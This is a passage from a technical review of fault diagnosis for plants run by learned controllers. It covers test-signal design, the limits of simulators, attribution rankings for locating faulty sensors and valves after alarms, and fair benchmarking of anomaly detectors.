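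In *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025) measure how well a signal separates two faults by the squared difference between the predicted measurements, relative to their uncertainty. Each pulse in the example scores (0.10/0.1)² = 1. The score can also be zero, and then no amount of data will separate the faults. The paper illustrates this with two actuators, the second of which may be at half strength. If the controller never uses the second actuator, the healthy and faulty models always predict the same measurements.

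Their method chooses each command to maximise the geometric mean of the scores over all pairs of faults. An ordinary average could be high because one pair is far apart, even if another pair is identical. The geometric mean is zero if any pair is identical, so the optimiser has to separate them all.

They tested the method on a simulated satellite that might have lost torque on one of its three axes. With commands from an ordinary attitude controller, the diagnosis failed in more than 45% of trials, even with long records. With test commands, failures dropped quickly and the method found the fault sooner. Limiting the commands to half their normal range made the results worse. Errors of up to 10% in the fault models, together with small unknown torques, made little difference.

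In a second simulation, of leaks in two connected water tanks, the list of models omitted the actual fault in 20% of trials. To handle such cases, Kong and colleagues reject any model that fits the data too poorly. Without this check and a related safeguard, the method assigned every unlisted fault to a listed cause, so the failure rate approached 20%. An engineer testing the example plant would make the same mistake by considering only actuator faults when the cause was a side reaction.

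### The cost of disturbing a plant

*Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) states the usual requirement that a test signal affect the system's useful output as little as possible. This requirement conflicts with the need for a clear result. In a robot experiment from *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), stronger test signals pushed the robot further from its intended path.

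Safety limits can rule out a test. Heirung and Mesbah count a fault as diagnosable only if the engineer can reveal it without breaking the plant's limits. By this definition, a weak emergency cooling valve may be undiagnosable in normal operation if opening it far enough to measure its effect would chill the reactor.

The controller can stay on during a test, and usually should. Heirung and Mesbah review work in which feedback did not reduce the signal size needed to guarantee a diagnosis in the worst case, but could keep the plant under better control during the test. *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) notes that most designs still assume there is no feedback. It recommends building the test into model predictive control, which can enforce safety limits. Most learned controllers have no built-in way to enforce such limits, so separate rules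 have to limit the sum of the controller's output and the test signal.

Running a test only after an alarm reduces the amount of testing. An attribution monitor could trigger nine pulses on the valve it flags, instead of routinely testing every valve. Regular tests are still worthwhile for equipment that rarely moves, because a fault there may never trigger an alarm.

### Using changes that happen anyway

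Many plants change setpoints as part of normal production, and each change works as a test. Suppose the operator of the example plant raises the setpoint by 1. The controller immediately raises its command by 0.8, and the next temperature is 0.40 higher if the actuator is healthy and 0.20 higher if it is at half strength. This gap is twice the gap from the 0.4 pulse, so three setpoint changes separate the two cases as well as nine pulses do, without any extra disturbance to the product.

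Such changes can mislead if something else changes at the same time. Suppose the setpoint rises because the plant is switching to a product grade that releases extra heat, adding 0.20 to the temperature at every step. With a half-strength actuator, the temperature would then rise by 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, the same as with a healthy one. Setpoint changes within one grade are more reliable evidence. A small change in each direction is better still, because constant extra heat cancels when the engineer compares the two responses.

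### When a simulation can replace a plant test

A simulation can show what a fault would do. For example, if the weak actuator and the side reaction both settle at the same temperature and command in simulation, the engineer can conclude that records of steady operation will not separate them. The engineer can then try different pulses in the simulation and use the gentlest one that does. But the simulation can't show which of the two faults the real plant has.

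A simulator built from ambiguous records can also be wrong about the plant, even if it matches those records. Suppose an engineer fits one to routine records with d = 0 and gets a = 0.7 and b = 0.25 instead of 0.9 and 0.5. With the present controller, the simulator reproduces the records perfectly. But it predicts that a pulse of 0.4 will raise the temperature by 0.10, whereas a healthy actuator raises it by 0.20. An engineer relying on that prediction would think a healthy actuator was twice as strong as it should be, and that one at half strength was normal. Before relying on a simulator, the engineer should compare it with the plant's response to setpoint changes or test pulses not used to build it.

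Smaller errors in the simulator can also make the test miss more faults. If the simulator's actuator strength were 0.4 instead of 0.5, it would predict rises of 0.16 for a healthy actuator and 0.08 for a weak one, which puts the dividing line at 0.12. The real weak actuator produces 0.10, so a test of nine pulses would miss the fault about 27% of the time instead of 7%. Engineers can avoid this problem by recording the plant's response to a set of pulses while the actuator is known to be healthy, then using that record in later tests in place of the simulator's prediction.

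### Finding faults in the simulator

*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) checks simulators against equations that a correct simulator must satisfy. For instance, the position of a robot's fingertip has to match its joint angles, and the energy of a frictionless pendulum has to stay constant. If the simulated data violate one of these equations, the engineer knows which part of the physics to examine.

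The tests covered 15 faults injected into simulations of a robot arm and a two-link pendulum. The faults included wrong masses, a missing term and swapped measurements. The table shows how many each method detected.

| Method | Independent runs, no noise | Identical starting states, small noise | Names the violated equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general statistical tests | 10 to 12 | 6 to 8 | No |
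| Direct comparison of paired runs | Not possible | 15 | No |
| Physical equations | 15 | 12 | Yes |

In the independent runs, each general test also raised a false alarm on one of the two healthy simulations because it treated different starting states as different physics, while the equations caused no false alarms. When one of the general tests was run on the errors in the equations instead of the raw data, it located 14 of the 15 faults. The benefit therefore comes mostly from knowing the equations, and an engineer could do something similar for a chemical plant using its mass and energy balances.

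A further step identified the wrong constant in all seven faults that involved one, but in only two after the small noise was added. The step is therefore suitable for checking simulators but not for diagnosing a real plant from its sensor logs.

A successful training run does not show that the simulator is right. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael sped up a controller's training with a bonus calculated from the pendulum's energy. Bonuses from models with mass errors of 10%, 30% and 100% worked about as well as the bonus from the correct model. An engineer could therefore train a good controller using a model that would give badly wrong predictions for a fault test.

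They also compared 350 pairs of software releases across 11 published simulators and found no changes in the physics. They found a small error in the robot arm, which reported its joint angles and fingertip position from slightly different moments. The mismatch was about six billionths, too small to affect training, and one extra function call fixed it.

Different releases of another simulator, of an inverted double pendulum, agreed almost perfectly on the first step. They seemed to behave very differently after that because the system is chaotic, and rounding differences grew tenfold every 32 steps. An engineer comparing two versions of such a simulator should start both from the same state and compare the first step.

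The time step can also hide a fault. At the two-link pendulum's standard step of 0.2 seconds, calculation errors changed its energy so much that the energy equation could not reveal even a 30% error in a mass or a length. With a step of 0.05 seconds, the equation revealed errors of 0.1%. Before using an energy balance to check a plant simulator, an engineer should shorten the time step and see whether the imbalance shrinks.

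## Locating the faulty part after an alarm

An alarm in the Tennessee Eastman plant, which has 52 variables, does not identify the faulty part. Testing each of the plant's 11 valves with nine pulses would take about 30 hours. Attribution can shorten the search by ranking the variables by how much each contributed to the alarm.

The published accuracy figures for such rankings come from separate anomaly detectors and fault classifiers, so they may not apply to attributions of a controller's own commands.

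### From an alarm to a list of suspects

A practical procedure has six steps:

1. Save the measurements and commands from before and after the alarm, then run the checksum and the replay test on the controller. If either fails, the controller is the main suspect.
2. Estimate when the fault began, which may be long before the alarm.
3. Score every variable over a window that starts near that time, using more than one method.
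4. Combine the scores into one ranking, and group each valve with the sensors in its control loop.
5. Use the plant diagram and the order in which the variables changed to look for causes that fit the pattern, including causes that no instrument measures.
6. Give the operator about ten suspects, and check the likeliest with a second instrument, a test pulse or an inspection.

The simplest version only ranks the variables at the moment of the alarm. It looked accurate in early studies, but those studies tested it on ten attacks or fewer.

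### How often the top suspect is right

*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) uses 156 manipulations of industrial control systems (ICS), each of which replaced the value of a sensor or actuator with a false one while the plant was running. Forty-three came from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore, and 24 came from WADI, a water distribution system. The researchers created the other 89 in the Tennessee Eastman simulation. The results are relevant to ordinary faults because a sensor that reports a constant false value looks much like a frozen sensor, and a valve forced into the wrong position looks like a stuck one.

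They trained five types of detector. Three were neural networks that predict the next value of every variable from the last 50 samples. The networks raise an alarm when the average squared error exceeds its 99.95th percentile in healthy data. The other two detectors, an autoregressive model and a method called PASAD, model each variable separately.

The table shows how well each detector located the manipulated variable when the researchers ranked all variables by their errors at the first alarm. The average rank is the manipulated variable's position in that ranking divided by the number of variables, so a random order would score about 0.5.

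| Detector | Manipulations detected | Right variable ranked first | Right variable in top ten | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 128 | 8% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 47% | 0.304 |
| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU network | 86 | 30% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM network | 113 | 24% | 66% | 0.171 |

The best result for the top suspect was with the convolutional network, where it was correct for 40 of the 103 manipulations detected. The network missed another 53, so it both detected and correctly located only 26% of the full set.

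Fung and colleagues then replaced the raw errors with scores from three attribution methods. They used SHAP, saliency maps (each input multiplied by the slope of the detector's error) and LEMNA, a method from computer security that fits a simpler model around one input and uses that model's coefficients as scores. At the moment of detection, all three did worse than the raw errors with every network. For the convolutional network, their average ranks were between 0.224 and 0.257.

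The methods do work in a simpler test, in which the researchers altered one input of a network and left everything else consistent. Saliency maps ranked the altered variable far higher than raw errors did. Integrated gradients did not improve on saliency maps, possibly because no single reference input represents healthy operation well. In a real plant, however, the other variables respond to the fault, and the detector's input mixes healthy data, faulty data and these responses.

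### Waiting for the input window to fill

The mix of healthy and faulty samples in the network's input depends on when the alarm sounds. If the network detects a fault after five samples, 45 of the 50 samples in its input are still healthy, so attribution has little faulty data to use. If the alarm comes much later, the fault has already spread to other variables.

One SWaT attack shows the second problem. The attacker raised the reading of a chemical sensor, but the error in that reading was too small to trigger the alarm. The false reading shut down part of the treatment process, and one network raised an alarm more than 100 seconds later, when many other variables had also become abnormal.

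Both situations were common. The convolutional network detected 52 manipulations within the first 50 samples, 10 in the next 50, and 41 later. Fung and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores with an input window that began exactly when the manipulation did. The table gives the average ranks for the convolutional network, where lower is better.

| Ranking method | At detection, all cases | At detection, without alarms in the first 50 samples | Window starting at the true onset |
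|---|---|---|---|
| Raw errors | 0.187 | 0.121 | 0.164 |
| Saliency maps | 0.257 | 0.209 | 0.164 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.168 | 0.167 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.101 | 0.112 |

Starting at the onset improved all three attribution methods, but only LEMNA became clearly better than the raw errors. LEMNA's improvement from 0.246 to 0.112 would move the faulty part from about 13th place to sixth in a plant with 52 variables.

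An operator doesn't know the true onset, but the middle column suggests this may matter less than having a window full of faulty data. LEMNA did just as well at the time of the alarm when early alarms were excluded. However, the column covers only about half the cases, and their faults may have been easier to locate. At one sample a second, waiting for the window to fill takes less than a minute. At one sample every three minutes, it would take two and a half hours, so a slow plant needs a detector with a shorter window.

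LEMNA also worked on manipulations that the convolutional network had failed to detect, with an average rank of 0.106 when the window began at the onset. Raw errors did worse on these, with an average rank of 0.334. An engineer who learns of a fault another way, such as from a laboratory result, could therefore run attribution on the plant's stored data even if the detector never raised an alarm.

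### Frozen sensors, drifting sensors and valves

Accuracy also depended on which part the researchers manipulated. These are the average ranks for the convolutional network with the onset known:

| Ranking method | Sensors | Continuous actuators | On-off actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw errors | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Saliency maps | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

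Attribution was much better than raw errors at finding continuous actuators, such as a valve that can open to any position. On-off pumps and valves were the hardest to find with every attribution method, probably because the methods treat "on" and "off" as points on a continuous scale, although the equipment has no states in between. The difference may also come partly from the plants themselves, because most of the continuous actuators were in the simulation and all the on-off ones were in the water systems.

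Smaller manipulations were harder to locate with every method. Most of the manipulations held a variable at a constant value, but Fung and colleagues also tried adding a fixed offset to the true reading, as a biased sensor does, and moving the reading steadily away from its starting value, as a drifting sensor does. The table shows the results for the convolutional network at the moment of detection, averaged over the five cases that all three networks detected.

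| Manipulation | Similar fault | Time to detection | Raw errors | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value | Frozen sensor | 200 seconds | 0.075 | 0.117 |
| Fixed offset | Biased sensor | 694 seconds | 0.140 | 0.423 |
| Steady change | Drifting sensor | 1,232 seconds | 0.147 | 0.551 |

For the drifting sensor, LEMNA ranked the variables no better than chance, while ranking them by raw error still put the right one near the top. Five cases are too few for precise figures, but the other two networks showed the same pattern. For slow faults, engineers should give raw errors more weight, or at least not replace them with attribution.

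### Combining the rankings

Raw errors locate the faulty part best soon after a fault begins, and become less accurate as the fault spreads. Attribution tends to improve as the window fills. Fung and colleagues combined the two by adding the normalized scores from raw errors, saliency maps and LEMNA. For actuators, they gave the two attribution methods 2.5 times as much weight.

The combination outperformed every individual method at most time steps and did best 25 to 50 seconds after detection. The weight of 2.5 was chosen on the same manipulations used for this comparison, which may exaggerate the benefit, but even an unweighted average beat the individual methods. Only the individual methods were tested on the drifting sensors. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) notes that ensembles can help but that confounding variables and spurious correlations remain problems.

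### Later tests on the water systems

*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the comparison using an LSTM detector and averaged the scores over the 50 time steps after each detection. SHAP ranked the right variable first only 6% of the time on SWaT, but 71% of the time on single-variable attacks on WADI. LEMNA's results were almost the same. Accuracy at one plant is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at another, even when both treat or distribute water and use the same type of detector.

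Their own method fits a model that also scores pairs of variables. When an attacker on SWaT manipulated several variables at once, the method ranked one of them first 25% of the time, compared with 10% for SHAP and LEMNA, but the detector had found only eight such attacks. Over all SWaT attacks, the new method's average rank of 0.34 was worse than SHAP's 0.29.

A larger improvement came from changing the reference data. In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) take one sensor at a time and search the healthy records for the three stretches in which the other sensors' readings were most similar to their current ones. They replace the sensor's current values with its values from those stretches and measure how far the anomaly score falls. If it falls a lot, they treat the sensor as a suspected source of the anomaly.

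On SWaT, the new method's three highest-ranked variables included 54% of the manipulated ones on average. A standard version of SHAP reached 6%, and ShaTS, a Shapley method designed for time series, reached 39%. The new method's top three contained no manipulated variable in 14 of the 36 attacks. Its share rose to 59% with windows of 5 samples and fell to 29% with windows of 200. Each explanation took about 22 seconds, which is acceptable after an alarm but too slow to repeat every second.

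Mishra and colleagues also tried the method on a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. Process engineers judged that it identified the right group of sensors in nearly all the anomalies they reviewed. This is encouraging, but the researchers don't report how many anomalies the engineers reviewed.

Neither of these later studies included a ranking by raw errors, the simple method that had beaten attribution at the moment of detection. Mishra and colleagues' approach also has a weakness in a closed loop. It uses the other sensors to decide what is normal, but the controller's response may already have changed their readings.

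### Integrated gradients and SHAP on the same faults

In the water studies, researchers could check each ranking against a known manipulation. But the standard Tennessee Eastman faults often come from a condition that no instrument measures, so they have to judge the explanations in other ways.

In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM network to classify the faults, then explained its decisions with integrated gradients and SHAP. They averaged the attribution scores over the first 100 samples after each fault began. The network identified both faults in the table with 99% accuracy.

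| Fault | Highest scores, integrated gradients | Highest scores, SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 11: reactor cooling water temperature, random variation | Reactor cooling water flow (5.0), reactor temperature (4.3), cooling water outlet temperature (2.1) | Reactor temperature (5.7), reactor cooling water flow (4.0), cooling water outlet temperature (0.7) |
| 8: composition of feed stream 4, random variation | Reactor cooling water outlet temperature (6.4), reactor cooling water flow (1.6) | Compressor work (5.0), separator cooling water outlet temperature (2.3) |

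The methods agreed on the three main variables for fault 11, all of which belong to the reactor's cooling system, but they pointed to different equipment for fault 8. Gravanis and colleagues considered SHAP more informative for fault 8 because the variables it identified deviated further from normal, and they expected the largest deviations close to the cause. They based this judgement on process knowledge and did not score correctness numerically.

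This judgement is open to question. Fault 8 is a change in the feed's composition, yet both methods gave low scores to the measurements of components A, B and C in the stream entering the reactor. Under feedback, the largest deviations can also occur away from the cause. A classifier needs only variables that distinguish one fault from the others, and these may be far from the cause.

The explanations were better at identifying the affected part of the plant. They highlighted the feed valve for reactant A when its supply failed, and the feed valve for reactant C when its supply pressure fell. But the same three cooling variables stood out for faults throughout the reactor, including a change in cooling water temperature and a sticking cooling valve, and only the second of these would require an operator to repair the valve.

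### Why feedback puts the wrong part first

When a controller fully compensates for a fault, the valve it moved to do so may be the only thing that still looks abnormal. An accurate explanation of the alarm will then point to that valve, even though it is working properly.

In Fault 4 of the Tennessee Eastman plant, the reactor's cooling water arrives at a different temperature. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) describes how the cooling loop compensates by changing the valve position. The plant does not measure the incoming water's temperature, so the cause cannot appear in any ranking of the measured variables.

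Feedback can also make a healthy sensor look worse than a broken one, as in fault A of the example plant. The table shows how quickly this happens when there is no noise. It gives each signal's distance from normal in standard deviations of its healthy values, assumed to be 0.5 for the temperatures and 0.4 for the command.

| Steps since the fault | y1 (biased) | y2 (healthy) | Command u |
|---|---|---|---|
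| 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Settled | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Ranking sensors by deviation identifies the faulty one only for the first three samples. Samples arrive every three minutes, so the engineer has less than nine minutes of data that point to the right sensor.

### Separate models and shared models

The type of detector can also introduce errors. In *Coalitional Bayesian Autoencoders*, Yong and Brintrup (2021) studied networks that reconstruct sensor readings from machines run until they fail. They kept the original data from some sensors, which showed the machine wearing out, and replaced the data from the others with random samples from the healthy period. The replaced readings therefore had no real connection with those that showed wear.

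When one network handled all the sensors, the scores of healthy sensors often rose along with those of failing ones. Yong and Brintrup attribute this mainly to the shared network, in which activity caused by one sensor affects the reconstruction of another. The effect resembles the smearing in contribution plots. Training a separate network for each sensor greatly reduced it.

Fung and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because the two detectors that modelled each variable separately gave the worst rankings. The plant's response to the fault probably explains the difference. In Yong and Brintrup's study, healthy sensors could not react to the fault, whereas in a controlled plant many healthy variables do. A model of a valve alone does not include the temperature reading that made the valve move, so it flags the movement as another anomaly. In a closed loop, the engineer needs a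 detector that models the relationships between variables, along with a check for smearing.

### Onset, order and plant layout

On a CUSUM chart, the last sample before the alarm at which the sum was zero is a simple estimate of when the fault began. This estimate works best for sudden faults. With the slack used earlier for y1 − y2, the sum ignores any bias below about 0.1. A sensor that drifts by 0.001 per step would take 100 steps, or five hours, to reach that bias, so the estimated onset would be at least several hours late. Mishra and colleagues' method can also estimate the onset, by replacing short segments of a sensor's data to show when that sensor became abnormal.

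Once the engineer has an approximate onset, the order of the first changes can separate causes from responses. Without noise, the three faults in the example plant begin like this:

| Fault | First sample after the fault | Next sample |
|---|---|---|
| A: y1 biased by +2, d = 0 | y1 rises by 2 and the command falls by 1.2 | y2 falls by 0.6 |
| B: actuator at half strength, d = 2 | No recorded value changes | y1 and y2 rise by 0.2, and the command falls by 0.16 |
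| C: controller without its weight on d, d = 2 | The command rises by 0.8 | y1 and y2 rise by 0.4 |

Under fault A, a trusted copy of the controller would send the same command as the running controller, which leaves y1 as the suspected faulty part. Under fault C, the copy would send a different command. Under fault B, both thermometer readings change together before the command does, so the cause lies between the command and the temperature. It could be the actuator or an unmeasured source of heat, and a test pulse can distinguish the two.

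Noise makes these patterns harder to see. A rise of 0.2, for example, would not stand out in one sample. Slow faults can even reverse the order, so that the healthy sensor looks abnormal first. If the bias in y1 grows gradually, y2 reaches a three-standard-deviation limit when the bias is 2.5, but y1 doesn't reach its own limit until the bias is 3.75.

The plant's layout provides separate evidence. A piping diagram shows which equipment can affect which measurements, and roughly how long each effect takes. If material needs 20 minutes to flow from one tank to the next, a change in the second tank can't have been caused by something that happened in the first tank five minutes earlier. The engineer can also use the diagram to identify possible causes that no instrument measures, such as the temperature of the incoming cooling water.

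Learning these connections from plant records is much harder. *From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues, 2026) points out that feedback and missing measurements often make it impossible to recover the direction of cause and effect from such data. Its method models only which variables depend on each other. The paper reports near-perfect identification of root causes on SWaT, but links without directions cannot by themselves show whether a valve moved a temperature or responded to it, whereas a diagram drawn by the plant's engineers can.

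A learned controller complicates the diagram because it may connect every sensor to every valve. Attributing the controller's commands to its sensor readings could help the engineer trace a suspicious valve back to the reading that moved it. At the start of fault A, the command changes by −1.2, and y1, the broken sensor, accounts for all of it. After the plant settles, y2 deviates further from normal than y1, but y1 still ranks first because its score is twice the size of y2's. The broken sensor would also rank first if it were y2. The published comparisons do not test this use of attribution, and it would not identify faults in the actuator or the process.

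### How many suspects to show

Fung and colleagues surveyed seven practitioners, most of them in security or engineering roles, about how useful an imperfect list would be. The survey used an example from SWaT with 34 variables and varied the list's length and how often it would omit the true cause. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful), with the omission rate in brackets.

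| Suspects shown | High omission rate | Medium omission rate | Low omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 (70%) | 2.0 (40%) | 2.9 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.6 (50%) | 2.6 (30%) | 4.1 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.6 (40%) | 2.9 (20%) | 4.3 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.1 (30%) | 3.1 (10%) | 4.4 (5%) |

A list of all 34 variables always includes the cause, but it scored only 2.4. Practitioners therefore wanted a shorter list, but not one that often left out the faulty part. The medium rates roughly match the combined ranking's performance on SWaT, so a list of 10 or 20 variables from that ranking would be about "moderately useful". With raw errors alone, the neural networks omitted the cause from the top ten in 28% to 34% of detected cases. Judging by the ratings, practitioners would probably find such a list only slightly useful.

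Seven people are too few to settle how long the list should be, and they rated a hypothetical display instead of using one during a fault. Several also described false alarms that had led operators to search for a long time and find nothing. The accuracy figures don't account for these searches, because Fung and colleagues ranked suspects only for real manipulations. After a false alarm, the same software would still list ten suspects, even though none of them was faulty.

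In a larger study, *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners and found that they often struggled to diagnose alarms. Limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology made them reluctant to adopt AI tools. The researchers recommend interactive pilot projects in which operators can see how a tool reaches its results before they rely on it.

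## Comparing the monitors on the same faults

The monitors have been tested on different plants, with different faults and false alarm rates. To choose a monitor, an engineer needs results for all of them on the same plant and the same faults. No published study appears to provide this for a learned plant controller, but related work on landers, robots and cars shows how to run such a test and what can go wrong.

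### How to run a fair test

The engineer should inject each fault into a running simulation, so that the controller responds to it. Adding a bias to a stored log is easier but produces unrealistic data. In the example plant, an edited log would show y1 at 2 indefinitely, but feedback in the running loop brings it down to 0.8 and pushes the healthy sensor to −1.2. The engineer can then record each run once and give that recording to every monitor.

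Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, injected faults this way in seven simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to walking. Each fault began at a random time. Four types of fault affected the sensors (noise, a reading stuck at zero, a scaling error and slow drift), and four changed the physics, for example by adding wind or weakening the engine. Danesh and Fern corrupted at most a fifth of the sensors and avoided faults that made the controller fail soon afterwards, because a crash is trivial to detect.

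The test should cover a range of fault severities. In the example plant, a 10% loss of actuator strength produces a prediction residual of 0.04, about an eighth of the residual from a 50% loss. A monitor that catches the larger fault may therefore miss the smaller one. The operating conditions should vary too, since some faults have no effect when the disturbance is zero.

The monitors should be compared at the same false alarm rate, with each monitor's rate measured on healthy data not used to set its threshold. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), thresholds meant to give false alarm rates of 5% and 1% gave 10% and 5%, respectively. For a plant, a reasonable limit is one false alarm a week, or 0.03% of samples if the plant is sampled every three minutes. Verifying this rate takes roughly 100 weeks of healthy operation, which a simulator can generate quickly.

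The engineer should report the share of faults missed and the median detection delay for the rest. An alarm that was already sounding when the fault began should not count as a detection. Isolation accuracy should cover all the injected faults, including those the monitor missed, because a monitor that detects only obvious faults may locate those few very well.

Computing time matters less in a slow plant. *ReAP* (2026) lists run times of 10 to 776 milliseconds for several monitors of a robot policy that itself takes 67 milliseconds. Any of them would finish between samples taken three minutes apart. The staff time needed to respond to alarms is a larger burden. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends counting the cost of interventions along with missed failures, false alarms and warning time.

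The engineer must also decide in advance what the monitor should detect. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) compared two monitors of an image classifier and found that which was better depended on whether the goal was to detect altered images or the classifier's mistakes. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) explain that an unusual input is only a rough sign of an error, since a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on familiar ones. In a plant, an unusually warm feed should count as healthy if the controller handles it correctly.

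### The rivals to include

An attribution monitor should be compared with at least these four simpler methods from earlier sections: a parity check, an observer, T² on the controller's raw inputs, and a replay against a trusted copy. If these methods find the same faults as quickly, an attribution alarm is unnecessary.

The plant would probably run several simple methods together, so the engineer should test the best combination of them with and without attribution, at the same total false alarm rate. Even if attribution outperforms each method separately, it may not improve the combination.

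### What AUROC measures

Many comparisons report the AUROC (the AUC described earlier), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is convenient for comparing detectors because it requires no threshold, but a high value does not guarantee a useful alarm.

If the healthy and faulty scores are both Gaussian with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.874 means the average faulty score is 1.6 standard deviations above the healthy average. With a threshold that allows 0.05% false alarms, the monitor would then flag only about 5% of the faulty samples.

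Some studies also report the false alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of healthy samples that exceed the threshold when it is set to catch 95% of faulty samples.

### Eight detectors on a simulated lander

*OOD-RL-Bench*, released in July 2026, compares eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly. All the results come from one simulated lunar lander. At each step, a frozen reinforcement-learning policy receives eight values, including the lander's position, speed and tilt, and fires one of three engines or none.

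The researchers fitted every detector to 30 healthy runs and tested it on 20 runs for each anomaly. A run lasts up to 500 steps and the anomaly starts at step 166, which leaves up to 334 steps to detect it. The table gives averages over the nine anomalies.

| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics model | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
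| Time-series features | Unusual statistics over a recent window | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | Rarity compared with healthy data | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread between several predictions | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the data | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the healthy mean | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast similar trajectories separate | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
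| CUSUM | Accumulated deviations | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

The learned dynamics model had the best AUROC but the longest average delay. It predicts the next state from the current state and the policy's command. Its alarm threshold was the highest score in a held-out set of healthy data, and many faulty scores stayed below that level. Each run without an alarm counted as a delay of 334 steps, so missed faults account for much of the average.

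Most of the other detectors used a high percentile of the healthy scores as their threshold. Their false alarm rates therefore differ from the dynamics model's, which makes comparing the delays unfair. Some of the short delays probably come from false alarms. For example, when the lander's observations arrived late, the time-series detector raised its first alarm after 73 steps on average, although its AUROC for that anomaly was only 0.533.

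At 95% detection, the lowest false alarm rate was 38%, which would still be unusable in a plant. With one sample every three minutes, it would produce about 180 false alarms a day.

The next table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each anomaly. The researchers applied five anomalies to stored logs and four to the running simulation.

| Anomaly | Applied to | Best detector | AUROC | Delay in steps |
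|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Stored log | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Stored log | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Stored log | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Stored log | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0 |
| Delayed observations | Stored log | Learned dynamics model | 0.697 | 323 |
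| Stuck actuator | Running loop | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
| Larger movement at every step | Running loop | Learned dynamics model | 0.927 | 297 |
| Larger movement only when the main engine fires | Running loop | Learned dynamics model | 0.636 | 334 |
| Gradual increase in movement | Running loop | Learned dynamics model | 0.869 | 326 |

All the near-perfect results come from stored logs. In those runs the policy flew the lander using correct readings, and the researchers corrupted the logs afterwards. With live sensor faults, the policy would have responded to the false readings and changed the lander's path, so the results could be quite different. None of the nine anomalies is a constant bias in one sensor, which is a common fault in industrial plants.

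For the stuck actuator, kernel density detected the unusual states that the lander entered after the fault, but this did not identify the actuator as the cause. The dynamics model used the policy's command, while the benchmark separately stored the action that the lander took. Comparing the command with that action would have revealed the fault at the first step where they differed. In a plant with valve position sensors, an engineer can likewise compare the command with the measured position.

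The action-dependent change in dynamics was the hardest anomaly to detect. It affects only the steps when the main engine fires, so most of the data remain normal. The dynamics model had the best AUROC, 0.636, but its average delay was the full 334 steps, so it essentially never raised an alarm.

Fault severity had a large effect on detection. In one test, the researchers multiplied the lander's movement at each step by a constant. The dynamics model's AUROC was 0.927 when the constant was 2.2, the value used for the main result, but only 0.608 when it was 1.15. A benchmark with only large faults would have greatly overstated how well the model catches early wear.

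The dynamics model's lead may not carry over to other systems. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested a detector of the same type on other simulated tasks. When they added noise to observations of a robot arm, the detector's AUROC was 0.81 to 0.87 if the noise depended on its previous value, but about 0.50 if it depended on its previous two values. Their own detector uses only the average of a short window of readings and the similarity between the latest reading and the earlier ones. It scored 0.77 to 0.87 on the same tests and took two seconds to train instead of four minutes. But for severe changes to the arm's actions, the dynamics model scored 0.95 to 0.99, while the simple detector scored at most 0.72.

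None of the eight detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench* uses the policy's attributions or activations, so the benchmark is not evidence for or against monitoring them. But the trained policy is public, so a researcher could add an attribution monitor and run it on the same faults.

### Scores that rise during healthy runs

Some detectors' scores can rise even in a healthy run, because the lander's speed, height and engine use change as it descends. Every anomaly begins a third of the way through the run, so comparing scores before and after that point would make a detector whose score always rises look effective, even if it couldn't detect faults.

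They measured this effect by marking a false onset at step 166 in healthy runs. The AUROC should have been 0.5, but Lyapunov divergence scored 0.812, and five other detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

To correct for timing, they compared each faulty run with a healthy run from the same starting conditions, at the same steps. The AUROC for Lyapunov divergence fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so almost all its apparent success came from timing. The dynamics model's AUROC fell less, from 0.935 to 0.874. The tables above use the corrected values.

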